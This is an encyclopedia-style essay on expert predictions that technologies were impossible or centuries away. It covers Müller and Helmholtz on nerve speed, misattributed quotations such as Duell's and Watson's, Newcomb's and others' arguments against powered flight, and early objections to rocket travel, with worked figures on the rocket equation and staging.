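# Expert predictions that a technology was impossible or centuries away: the record from powered flight to brain emulation

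## What counts as a failed prediction of impossibility

A *feasibility judgement* is a scientist's or engineer's answer to whether anyone could build a proposed technology, and roughly when. It is an *impossibility prediction* if the answer is never, and a *long-delay prediction* if the answer is many decades or longer. Respected experts have made both kinds about aircraft, flights to the Moon, nuclear power, cloned mammals and capable machines. Events refuted some of these predictions within a few years, often enough that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made a half-joking law of it. The same history now comes up in arguments over whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Some neuroscientists think this is centuries away or further, and enthusiasts reply that experts once said the same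 about flight. The strength of that reply depends on what the historical record contains and on which predictions are counted as part of it.

A small case from physiology shows the difficulty. Johannes Müller, one of the leading physiologists of the early nineteenth century, wrote in his textbook *Elements of physiology* that we "shall probably never attain the power of measuring the velocity of nervous action". He explained in the same passage, quoted in the biography *Hermann von Helmholtz*, that observers can time light because it crosses immense spaces, but a nerve provides no such distance. He also thought that the nerve signal must travel about as fast as light.

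In the winter of 1849–50 Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve signal by timing it over a short length of frog's nerve. One electric circuit gave the nerve a shock. A second circuit, switched on at the same instant, ran through a galvanometer (a needle that a current deflects) until the muscle twitched and broke the circuit, so the swing of the needle showed how long the current had flowed. Helmholtz shocked the nerve at one point close to the muscle and at another five or six centimetres further away. The difference between the two delays, one or two thousandths of a second, was the time the signal took to travel the extra distance, which gave a speed of about 27 metres per second. Şerban (2025) writes in *Measurement under uncertainty* that the result convinced Müller.

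Müller knew as much about nerves as almost anyone alive, yet his judgement that the speed of a nerve signal would probably never be measured lasted less than twenty years. He guessed that the signal travelled at the speed of light, which would take it across five centimetres of nerve in under a billionth of a second. Nobody in 1850 could have timed that, so his pessimism was reasonable given the guess, but the guess was too high by a factor of about ten million. Müller also had one particular experiment in mind, timing a signal over a very long path. That is an *assumed design*, the particular way of building or measuring something that a person arguing against it takes for granted. He was probably right that physiologists had no method available, since the French physicist Claude Pouillet proposed the galvanometer method only in 1844, after Müller wrote. His mistake was to infer from this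 that they would probably never have one.

### Five claims that the lists run together

Popular lists of bad predictions rarely allow this kind of analysis. *Famous (mis)predictions* (Bennett, 1995) is a typical list, forwarded to a humour mailing list at MIT. The headers show four earlier senders, and hardly any of the twenty entries has a reference precise enough to look up. Only four are flat statements that a machine will not work or will not reach its destination: Lord Kelvin on flying machines, a newspaper on Robert Goddard's rockets, Admiral Leahy on the atomic bomb and Lee de Forest on reaching the Moon. A looser count could include the entries on drilling for oil and a new kind of exercise machine. Much of the rest has nothing to do with feasibility. Decca turns down the Beatles, Gary Cooper is glad not to be in *Gone with the Wind*, and an economist says in 1929 that share prices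 have reached a "permanently high plateau".

Even excluding predictions about films and pop groups, "it can't be done" can mean at least five different claims, each of which requires different evidence to refute.

- A law of nature forbids it. One working example refutes this. So does a demonstration that the critic misapplied the law, which can come long before any machine. An *existence proof* also does the job: something in nature or the laboratory that already does what engineers want the technology to do, as birds do for flight. A goose is heavier than air, so no law of physics rules out heavier-than-air flight as such.
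- No known materials or methods suffice. This is a claim about a particular date, and a later invention does not show that it was false when the speaker made it. To refute it one has to show that means available at the time were enough, perhaps in some neighbouring trade. What the later invention does refute is the forecast that usually rides along, that suitable means will never turn up. An existence proof is not much help here, since knowing that geese fly does not put a light enough engine in anyone's workshop.
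- It is centuries away. Only early arrival refutes this. Someone who says "three hundred years" cannot live to collect on it, and twenty years without the machine is weak evidence in the speaker's favour.
- It would cost too much. A working prototype leaves this claim untouched. The evidence against it is that somebody pays the full price and finds it worth paying, or that the price falls until people do. (When a government pays, for a war or for prestige, the verdict gets murky.)
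- It would be useless. Here the only test is whether people use it. In Bennett's list Marshal Foch calls aeroplanes interesting toys "of no military value", and whether or not Foch ever said so, nobody could say it who doubted that aeroplanes fly.

Claims about cost and usefulness are not feasibility judgements. Counting them as failed predictions of impossibility makes experts look worse at physics and engineering than they are, when they may only have misjudged customers. A speaker can also make several kinds of claim at once, or give no reason for a prediction. In Bennett's list, Kelvin simply calls flying machines "impossible", and nobody could tell from that alone which claim to test.

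### Scoring a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires its exact wording, its date, the speaker's expertise in the relevant field, any deadline, and the event that settles it. Even in Müller's case, which is among the clearest, each of these takes some care to establish.

Müller's "probably never" is a hedged forecast, and dropping the "probably" would make it a flat one. Someone who says "probably" expects to be wrong now and then, so the right test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Testing calibration requires a series of forecasts rather than a single case.

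The date of Müller's prediction is approximate. The German text of his book goes back to the 1830s and an English edition appeared in 1843, so the prediction stood for between six and seventeen years. That is precise enough for most purposes, but in other cases a ten-year difference determines whether a statement was a fair description of its time or a blunder.

The person who knows most about the object of a technology may not be an authority on the methods it requires. Müller was an expert on nerves, but the question depended on timing very short intervals. The experts on that were physicists and gunners, who wanted to know the speed of projectiles. Werner Siemens, then a lieutenant in the Prussian artillery, published a survey of the available devices in 1847. A title such as "professor of physiology" is therefore not enough to establish whether someone was an expert on the question.

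A prediction that something will never happen has no deadline. It can fail at any time, but waiting can't prove it correct; one can only record how many years it has stood. A scorer who counts only settled cases will therefore count failures but never successes, which is unfair. The event that settles a prediction also has to come from its wording, not from whatever happened later. This is easy for Müller, who said we would probably never have a measured speed. With a phrase like "practical aeroplane" or "thinking machine", people can argue for years after the event about whether it has happened.

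### The Duell and Watson quotations

A prediction can count as failed only if somebody made it. The last entry in Bennett's list is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", attributed to Charles H. Duell, who headed the US Patent Office from 1898 to 1901, and dated 1899. Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, found the opposite opinion in Duell's annual report for that year. Duell described the growth in patents from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, quoted President McKinley on the nation's need for invention, and asked Congress to help improve the patent system.

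The legend is much older than its connection with Duell. In 1843 an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, wrote that the progress of the arts seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Eber Jeffery took this for a rhetorical flourish in 1940, and the context supports that reading. Conversable Economist's *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell, Former U.S. Commissioners of Patents* (2015) recounts that Ellsworth used the same report to ask for a bigger building and more equipment and to predict great things for electricity. In *Anecdote Origin*, O'Toole (2023) found the resignation story in an 1883 trade journal, where an unnamed patent examiner of about 1843 decides that human inventiveness has reached its limit, resigns, and takes up portrait painting.

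The famous wording seems to have started as a joke. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, found it in *Punch's Almanack* for 1899, in the mouth of an office boy at a publisher's who is explaining to a visiting genius why the firm needs no clerk to examine patents. After that the sentence and the resignation story merged, and the date wandered. A children's sermon of 1920 has a resignation letter of 1833; a newspaper column of 1939 has 1883; an editorial of 1957 has the director of the office resigning in 1836. In 1976 Richard Lesher of the US Chamber of Commerce moved the scene to 1899, with the director urging McKinley to close the office. (The almanack and the new version share a year, which may be no accident, though nobody has shown a link.)

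A 1981 book of errors repeated Lesher's version without naming the director. In 1984 a second book, *The Experts Speak*, named Duell and cited the 1981 book as its source for the name. TRW then used the line in full-page magazine advertisements. When Sass wrote to ask for the primary source, TRW's advertising manager sent back the titles of the two books. Even an otherwise careful post at Conversable Economist makes copying errors, giving Sass the wrong first name and describing this retired General Electric librarian as an employee of General Motors.

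The other stock quotation has more basis in fact. "I think there's a world market for about five computers" is usually attributed to Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943. Kevin Maney, a biographer of Watson, searched speeches and documents for it and found nothing, and the IEEE Computer Society's biographical page describes it as "probably apocryphal". IBM archivists believe it grew out of a stockholders' meeting on 28 April 1953. Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told the meeting that IBM had shown the paper plan for one model, the 701, to some twenty possible customers, at a rent of $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The company had expected five orders and got eighteen. The final number was nineteen, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 21st*. On this account, the original remark was about one product in one country, and its point was that demand had exceeded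 expectations.

IBM's explanation is a conjecture, and IBM is an interested party. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in 1965 that Watson had put American demand at five machines at most, so some version of the story was circulating by then. Later versions disagree about who said it and when. A newspaper columnist in 1985 dated it to 1958, and the Freakonomics blog attributed the 1943 remark to Watson's son. The date matters a great deal because a forecast Watson made in 1943 would have held up for most of a decade.

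Even without the Watson line, there is evidence that some experts of the period thought a few computers would be enough. Sir Charles Darwin, head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and grandson of the naturalist, wrote in 1946 that one machine might well be enough for the whole country. *Three digital computers* (Landau 2008) cites a 1969 lecture by Lord Bowden, who had joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950 and consulted the mathematician Douglas Hartree. Hartree told him that the three machines then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations that Britain would ever need. Bowden was recalling the remark eighteen years later, but he had heard it first-hand, and he added that Hartree used to tell the story against himself. Hartree was an authority on computing who misjudged the demand for computers, but he could hardly have doubted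 that they were possible when three were already being built.

Checking of this kind removes fake quotations and misfiled cases, but it doesn't correct for a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the examples were chosen for their outcome. The surviving quotations were collected because they had turned out to be wrong. Even Müller's sentence is retold because Helmholtz disproved it. Nobody collects the statements in old textbooks that some quantity would never be measured when, so far, it hasn't been. Without them, we can't calculate a *base rate* of failure, the share of all predictions of a given kind that turn out false, because a list of failures supplies only the numerator, however long and well sourced it is.

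## Heavier-than-air flight, 1888 to 1908

Most of the famous sceptics about aeroplanes left only a sentence or two on the subject and gave no reasons. Two Americans, the geologist Joseph LeConte and the astronomer Simon Newcomb, published full arguments based on size, so readers can look for the step that went wrong.

LeConte argued in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888 that a true flying machine was physically impossible. Birds are usually cited as proof that flight is possible, but LeConte used them to estimate the most a flying machine could weigh. He observed that no bird much heavier than fifty pounds can fly, though evolution has had ages to produce one, and concluded that fifty pounds must be close to the limit for a flying animal. He thought the limit for a machine couldn't be higher, because muscle and bone make a better engine for their weight than anything an engineer could hope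 to build. But a machine carrying an engine, fuel and a man would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.

The weak step is the one about muscle, and it got weaker quickly. Octave Chanute, a civil engineer who collected reports of flying experiments from all over the world, gave the figures in the *Conclusion* to his 1894 survey *Progress in Flying Machines*. A bird's flight muscles deliver about one horsepower for every 20 pounds of their weight in ordinary flight. The lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but by 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8. LeConte was right about the engines of 1888 and out of date within six years. In 1894 he partly revised his verdict in the same magazine. (The fifty-pound limit hasn't lasted either. By most estimates the largest pterosaurs, extinct flying reptiles, weighed several times that.)

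### The square-cube argument

Newcomb was probably the best-known astronomer in the United States when *McClure's Magazine* published his article *Is the Airship Coming?* in September 1901. In it, he compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine has eight times the volume, and therefore eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the load. Its engine gives more than four times the horsepower of the smaller one but less than eight.

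Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed. Animals seemed to confirm this, since most fliers are insects and the largest is the condor, which is said to fly with difficulty after a heavy meal. He predicted that, with the materials of 1901, the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

Newcomb's second article, in *The Independent* of 22 October 1903, made the same argument using buttons. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of the article, reproduces the passage. Newcomb imagined an inventor who makes a flying machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry one button. A copy twice the size "may carry two or three buttons" but not more than four. He then asked how many enlargements it would take before the machine could no longer hold itself up. He didn't work out the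 answer, but it follows from his rule. If the first machine weighs a quarter as much as a button, which fits his figures, the weights in buttons are as follows.

| Size | Weight of machine | Weight the wings can support | Left over for a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¼ | 1¼ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 128 | 80 | none, and it falls |

Three doublings turn a flying toy into dead weight, while it is still far too small to carry a person.

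The table holds only if all four machines fly at the same speed. A wing's lift is proportional to its area and to the square of its airspeed, so a machine with twice the load per square foot needs to fly only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. The machine in the last row needs 128 units of lift and gets 80, but it can make up the difference by flying about 26 per cent faster. At 2.8 times the original speed, it could carry 512 buttons, the original load scaled up in full.

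Newcomb acknowledged this in his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, whose last chapter reprints most of the *Independent* article. He explained that for any tilt of the wing, one can calculate a speed at which it will bear any required weight, and he said inventors based their hopes on this point. He objected that nobody could land such a machine. Only speed holds the pilot up, he argued, so the pilot would fall on slowing down, and he had seen no convincing design for landing safely. The size argument therefore depended on the landing argument, which in turn depended on how fast the machine would actually have to fly.

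The law about size describes a real difficulty. A copy with the same shape and twice the dimensions has eight times the weight and about eight times the drag. It also flies 1.4 times as fast, so it needs about eleven times the power, since power is drag multiplied by speed. Newcomb estimated that its engine would supply between four and eight times the power. Each doubling therefore leaves less spare power, and at some size a scaled copy will fail to fly. The Wright brothers had encountered this problem as boys. They recalled in The Century in 1908 that they had built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter driven by rubber bands and found, to their astonishment, that "the larger the 'bat,' the less it flew". But the size at which a machine fails depends on how much spare power the original has, which has to be determined by measuring engines and wings, and Newcomb offered no such measurements.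 Chanute had written in 1894 that the law would set some limit but that nobody yet knew where. He also noted that a small wing at high speed can carry as much as a large one at low speed.

Designers also don't have to build a scaled copy. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, pointed out that a designer could escape the law by changing the model in a way that amounted to combining many small machines. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that his law covered only machines on the same model throughout. He asked how anyone would apply the combined force of ten thousand watch-case flyers to lifting one man, but did not pursue the point. This was a large concession, because a biplane, with two wings stacked one above the other, already goes some way towards what Bell described. It doubles the area without making either wing longer. Chanute had flown biplane gliders in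 1896.

Newcomb's prediction about the insect was already wrong when he made it. In May 1896, Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, tested two steam-driven models, and one of them flew, according to *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, a chapter on his work. The model that flew carried no one, but it weighed about 25 pounds and had wings nearly 14 feet across, which made it much larger than a watchmaker's toy.

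### Newcomb's requirements and the Wright Flyer

Newcomb stated what a man-carrying machine would need, so his claim is much easier to check than a simple statement that such a machine was impossible. The machine Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903 met hardly any of his conditions.

| | What Newcomb said was needed | The 1903 Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | a metal sheet 20 metres square (about 4,300 square feet) | about 510 square feet, on two wings |
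| Weight | no more than a ton for the sheet alone | about 750 pounds, pilot included |
| Material | a metal as stiff as a board at 1 mm thick (1901); a substance 100 times as strong as steel (1906) | spruce, ash, muslin and steel wire |
| Engine | powerful but very light (1901); a force "hitherto unsuspected" (1906) | a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower |
| Speed | several hundred feet per second | about 44 feet per second through the air |

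The speed in the last row comes from the longest flight of the day, 852 feet in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind. That is about 10 miles an hour over the ground and 30 through the air.

Newcomb's 1901 requirement for a metal is odd, because aluminium, which is much lighter than steel, was already on sale. A steel sheet of the size he described would weigh about three tonnes, and an aluminium one only about 1.1. But aluminium wasn't stiff enough, since a sheet a millimetre thick bends too easily. Newcomb looked for stiffness in the material, while the Wrights, who had no such material either, got it from the structure of their wings. Struts and diagonal wires joined the two surfaces into a kind of bridge truss, with thin cloth stretched over the ribs.

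Speed was also much less of a problem than Newcomb supposed. He estimated that a flat plane ten feet square could carry a man without exceeding "a few hundred feet a second". With his figure of 150 pounds for the man, the load is 1.5 pounds per square foot. The Flyer carried almost exactly the same load per square foot at an airspeed of 44 feet per second, or 30 miles an hour. Newcomb's estimate was reasonable for a flat plate at the tiny slope he had in mind, two or three parts in a hundred, but the Wrights used curved wings at a steeper angle. Because the Flyer flew into a stiff wind, it touched down at about the pace of a running man.

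Power turned out to be the easy part. The Wrights had designed for a total weight of 600 pounds and an engine of eight horsepower, and when the engine proved more powerful than expected, they used the extra power to carry 150 pounds of reinforcement. Chanute's 1894 estimate that one horsepower could sustain 100 pounds was too optimistic, since the Flyer's figure was about 62. But he had also calculated that engines weighing 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower would probably be adequate, and the Wrights' engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Maxim's steam engine would also have been light enough.

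Chanute called balance the most important and difficult of the remaining problems, and the Wrights wrote that almost every experimenter had failed to master it. To control balance, they let the pilot twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. Newcomb hardly discussed balance. He focused on whether a machine could lift its own weight, which experimenters had by then mostly stopped worrying about.

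### What Newcomb called impossible

The *Independent* article responded to Langley's attempt on 7 October 1903 to launch a full-sized machine from a houseboat on the Potomac. The machine fell into the river. In his most quoted sentence, Newcomb wrote that nobody could build a practicable machine for flying long distances out of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force". He thought this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact. The sentence's exact date is uncertain. It appears at the end of the 1906 chapter, which Newcomb described in the preface to *Side-lights on Astronomy* as mainly from *The Independent* and partly from *McClure's*. It is not in the *McClure's* article, so it probably dates from October 1903. However, Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* cites only the book for this sentence, though it gives page numbers for other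 lines from the *Independent* article.

By repeating "known" in that sentence, Newcomb limited his claim to existing means. He did not think that a law of nature forbade flight, and he allowed that a new discovery, perhaps even a way to control gravity, might change everything. He also exempted airships (powered balloons), because greater size helps a floating craft but hurts a winged one. He suggested an airship 200 feet across and 800 to 1,000 feet long. (The *Hindenburg*, which carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, was 804 feet long but much narrower.) He did rule out a winged machine made from the materials and engines of his day. That claim was false when he wrote it, because the Wrights built such a machine within weeks from things that were for sale.

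Newcomb seems to have become more pessimistic after the Wrights had flown. In his 1903 article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he did not claim that failure was "a necessary conclusion from any past experience", and he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the 1906 text he dropped the disclaimer and changed "quite likely" to "not impossible". By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing, in October 1905, but few people had seen the flight and fewer believed it. Reporters who came to the 1904 trials near Dayton had seen engine trouble and lost interest. *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of that disbelief, gives Newcomb's authority as one reason Americans dismissed the reports.

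Another line attributed to Newcomb, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known source, and Today in Science History is still asking readers to find one. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quoted the genuine passage against Newcomb two years after his death, but with the words "and not till then" added to his list of conditions for a flying machine.

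In 1908, the year the Wrights began to fly in public, Newcomb accepted that flight was practicable. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), an editorial in a New Zealand newspaper, summarises the article he published that September in *The Nineteenth Century*. Newcomb asked whether flight would ever serve "some practical purpose in the world's work" and thought it would do so only in a few unimportant cases. He argued that an aeroplane needs more wing to carry more weight and cannot stop in the air for repairs, and that an airship would have to be at least half a mile long to compete with ocean steamers. In war, he thought, one man with a repeating rifle could disable a whole fleet of airships, and a bomb dropped from a safe height of two miles would almost certainly miss.

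The 1903 flights could not refute these claims, which are about cost and usefulness, but later events did. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in November 1911, and by the end of the 1950s more people were crossing the Atlantic by air than by sea. Newcomb was largely right about freight, since ships still carry most of the world's goods. But in 1908 he reused the wing-area argument without addressing the evidence against it, and he was wrong about the size of aircraft a second time.

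### Kelvin, the *New York Times* and Wilbur Wright

Lord Kelvin's reputation as a denier of flight rests mostly on the statement that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, usually dated 1895. In *The Wright Flyer*, an online discussion of such quotations, Mr. Miskatonic complained that the only one with a source was a different one, from a letter to Major Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who flew man-carrying kites and was trying to revive Britain's Aeronautical Society. *Lord Kelvin citáty*, a Czech collection of quotations, dates the letter to 8 December 1896 and describes it as a reply to an invitation to join the society, which Kelvin declined. In QuoteWise's version, he wrote that he had been greatly interested in the kites but had not "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and expected no good results from the trials then going on.

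Kelvin was a great physicist, and his confident opinion about heavier-than-air flight was wrong. But he gave it in a private letter of polite refusal, with no argument and no date by which anyone could test it, and he claimed only to lack faith. The letter is therefore much weaker evidence about expert reasoning than Newcomb's four pages in *McClure's*.

The most extravagant figure of the period appeared in an unsigned *New York Times* editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, two days after Langley's machine fell into the Potomac. It put the arrival of a machine that would really fly at "from one million to ten million years" away. In context the figure is a joke, though people now quote it as a forecast. The writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, or ten thousand for a bird with none, and then multiplied both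 by a thousand for mathematicians and mechanics working on passive matter. The writer plainly thought that Langley was wasting his time, and the Wrights flew 69 days later, so the paper deserves criticism for its judgment, but the figure should not be counted among expert estimates. The paper was more sober but no better judged on 10 December, when it urged Langley to give up airships for "more useful employments", one week before the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) reprints that advice.

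Wilbur Wright's remark is harder to dismiss, because nobody was better placed to judge. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* traces it to his speech accepting a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908. He said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years", and that the shock of being so wrong had made him avoid all predictions since. The only evidence for the remark is his own memory seven years later, in a speech where it made a good story, but it fits what the brothers wrote about 1901.

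In the summer of 1901 the Wright brothers took a glider of 308 square feet to Kitty Hawk. It was larger than any their predecessors had thought safe, but it produced far less lift than the published tables predicted, and it turned the wrong way when they warped the wings. They concluded that everyone's calculations were unreliable and that all the experimenters were "simply groping in the dark". Wilbur, one of several inventors who doubted their own success, guessed that flight was fifty years away, which was understandable when he had just found that the field's basic data were wrong. The brothers then built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. In the autumn of 1902 they made almost a thousand glides in a new machine designed from the results. It had taken them about a year to gain the knowledge Wilbur lacked when he made his guess.

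### Newcomb's warning about past wonders

In 1901 Newcomb refused to give a plain no to the question of whether invention alone could produce an airship. If he did, he wrote, people would cite philosophers who had declared things impossible that later happened. Lists of failed predictions were therefore already a standard argument against sceptics before his own prediction joined them. His reply has held up better than the rest of the article. He argued that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference when applied to a wonder that people have long sought and never found. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to square the circle with ruler and compass, and their successors eventually proved that it is impossible.

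Newcomb also cited an expedition to Texas, paid for by Congress, to make rain by setting off explosives. Enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who called the plan absurd, but the scientists were right. Newcomb asked why nobody proposed to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite, since the two schemes were much alike. He also argued that progress in general is poor evidence for any particular hope, because someone asked in 1800 to imagine the wonders of the coming century would have put flying machines high on the list and left out the railway and the telephone.

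The logic is sound, even though he was wrong about aeroplanes. His mistake was the rule he used in its place. In the 1906 chapter he wrote that people almost never solve a problem their predecessors have worked on in vain, except by discovering some agency those predecessors had no conception of. This rule treats a long run of failures as strong evidence against success by ordinary invention, but it is strong evidence only if the later attempts resemble the earlier ones. Steam engines had lost most of their weight between 1890 and 1894, petrol engines were improving, and from late 1901 the Wrights had wing measurements that no one before them had. None of these was an unknown force of nature, but together they made the centuries of failure a poor guide to what would happen in 1903.

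## Rockets and a crewed flight to the Moon, 1920 to 1969

No animal has ever flown to the Moon, so the people who proposed sending a rocket there had to rely on theory rather than an example from nature. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, published an analysis of spaceflight by rocket in 1903. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, the tsar's authorities seized the journal because of a different article, and hardly anyone read his. Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, worked on the problem independently and published a treatise through the Smithsonian Institution in 1919. From then on, sceptics could check the calculations. Several did their own, and where they showed their working, we can usually find the specific error.

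### Thrust in a vacuum

Goddard's treatise was mostly about lifting instruments higher than balloons could take them, but near the end he calculated the mass needed to send one pound out of the Earth's gravity. A Smithsonian press release emphasized this calculation, and newspapers across the country ran stories about a Moon rocket. Within days the *New York Times* printed an unsigned editorial, *A Severe Strain on Credulity* (1920). Its writer thought the rocket a practicable way to explore the upper air, but objected that beyond the atmosphere "its flight would be neither accelerated nor maintained" by firing its remaining charges. The writer supposed that a rocket needs air to push against.

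A rocket pushes against its own exhaust. The gas carries momentum backwards and the rocket gains the same amount forwards, whether or not there is air behind it. Air slightly reduces the thrust, because its pressure works against the gas leaving the nozzle. Goddard had settled this by experiment in 1916, four years before the editorial. The historian Paul Carter describes in *Rockets to the Moon* how Goddard fired a revolver in a vacuum and showed that it still recoiled. In *That Moon Rocket Proposition*, a reply to his critics, Goddard (1921) reported that the thrust was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than in ordinary air.

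The writer correctly identified action and reaction as the relevant law but misapplied it. The writer also accused Jules Verne of the same mistake because his travellers escape from an orbit round the Moon by firing rockets, which is how every Apollo crew that orbited the Moon later came home.

Later retellings make the editorial look worse than it was. Smithsonian magazine and Spy Hill's *A Severe Strain on the Credulity* reproduce a shortened text in which the writer flatly states that Goddard does not understand action and reaction. The full sentence goes on "to say that would be absurd", and the writer adds that Goddard "only seems to lack" what high schools teach. This is sarcasm and not much kinder, but the last paragraph concedes that the rocket "may reach the moon" if it gains enough speed before it leaves the air and if someone aims it well enough. The editorial therefore did not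 predict that hitting the Moon was impossible. Its author was also a journalist, while the scientific institution involved was paying for Goddard's work. Even the concession would not have been enough for Apollo, whose rocket had only about a quarter of its final speed when the first stage dropped away, some forty miles up, and gained the rest in a near-vacuum. The *Times* printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off.

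### Fifteen thousand calories

A. W. Bickerton, a former professor of chemistry in New Zealand who had taught Ernest Rutherford, made a more quantitative objection in 1926. Arthur C. Clarke found it in the public library in Colombo and printed it in his book *Profiles of the Future*. Arsov (2025) reproduces the passage from that book in *Quotes*, so both the date and the wording come from Clarke's copy.

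Bickerton reasoned that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape the Earth. At that speed, each gram has kinetic energy equal to 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, which he called "our most violent explosive", releases fewer than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that it has only a tenth of the energy needed to escape the Earth, even with nothing to carry, and that the proposal "appears to be basically impossible".

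The arithmetic is right, but it was a mistake to require the explosive to escape too. A rocket burns its fuel on the way up and leaves the exhaust behind, so the energy from many grams of fuel can go into one gram of cargo. Clarke also objected to the choice of nitroglycerine, because a rocket needs energy rather than a violent explosion, and kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases roughly 50% more energy for its weight. His example was Luna 2, the Soviet probe that struck the Moon in September 1959. It weighed about half a ton, and sending it there took several hundred tons of kerosene and oxygen.

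Clarke slightly understated the difficulty in his reply. He concluded that a rocket would need "at least ten pounds" of nitroglycerine for every pound that escapes Earth's gravity. That minimum is correct, but even a perfect rocket would need about 23 pounds, because much of the energy goes into moving the exhaust.

Bickerton did not speak for the scientific establishment. The Daily Graphic's *A Belated Apology* reports that New Zealand once denounced him as an astronomical heretic, and that its astronomers later made him their only honorary member. Having his own ideas rejected by experts did not make him more careful when judging other people's.

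In August 1935, after Bickerton's death, the newspaper columnist Kickshaws repeated his argument in *Random Notes* without naming him, giving the same two energy figures and the same conclusion, that the idea was "basically impossible". Kickshaws thought someone would first have to invent an explosive about fifty times as powerful as any known. The column mainly discussed a shell fired at the Moon, and Bickerton too wrote of "shooting at the moon", so the assumed design was at least partly a gun. The French aviation pioneer Robert Esnault-Pelterie had already distinguished guns from rockets. He told Commander H. M. Daniel, in *By Rocket to the Moon*, that nobody could ever travel through space in a projectile fired from a gun, but that a rocket was different because it gets lighter as it burns and gravity weakens as it climbs.

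### The rocket equation

How much fuel a rocket needs depends mainly on how fast the exhaust leaves it. Suppose a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass of gas d*m* at speed *u*. The momentum of the gas has to balance the momentum the rocket gains, so the rocket's speed rises by *u* d*m*/*m*. Each kilogram of fuel therefore adds more speed than the one before, since there is less rocket left to push. Adding up all these small gains gives the rocket equation:

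*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), or equivalently *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(*v*/*u*)

Here *v* is the total speed gained, *m*₀ is the mass at launch and *m*₁ is the mass when the fuel has run out. *m*₀/*m*₁ is called the *mass ratio*. The equation leaves out air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, both of which somewhat reduce the speed gained.

A rocket needs a speed of 11.2 km/s to escape the Earth. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, *v*/*u* is 3.73 and the mass ratio is e^3.73, or about 42.

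| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio needed for 11.2 km/s | Fuel and oxygen as a share of launch mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s | about 73,000 | over 99.99% |
| 2 km/s (roughly the German V-2) | about 270 | 99.6% |
| 3 km/s (kerosene and oxygen) | about 42 | 97.6% |
| 4.4 km/s (good hydrogen engines) | about 13 | 92% |

Goddard (1919) explained why the exhaust speed in the first column matters so much. It is in the exponent of the formula for the starting mass, so making the gas five times as fast reduces the starting mass to its fifth root. In the table's terms, raising the speed from 1 km/s to 5 km/s would cut the mass ratio from 73,000 to about 9. Goddard therefore began by measuring how inefficient ordinary rockets were, then tried to build a better one.

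The last column shows why a sceptic could reasonably worry. At an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, only 2.4 per cent of the launch mass is left for the tanks, engines and cargo. If the tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant (the fuel and oxygen), even a rocket with no cargo has a mass ratio of only 11 and a top speed of 7.2 km/s. It could not reach orbit, let alone the Moon. Anyone who assumed a single kerosene rocket built like that would have been right to call the trip impossible.

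Engineers get round this with *staging*, which means stacking several rockets and dropping each one when it is empty. If three stages of the same construction each supply a third of the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only 3.5. Including its tanks and engines, each stage and its load together weigh about 4.6 times as much as the load alone. The first stage carries the other two stages and the cargo, so the factors multiply, and the whole stack weighs 4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6, or about 98 tonnes for every tonne that escapes. A two-stage rocket would weigh about 204 tonnes. Both are heavy, but neither requires a new fuel or a new material.

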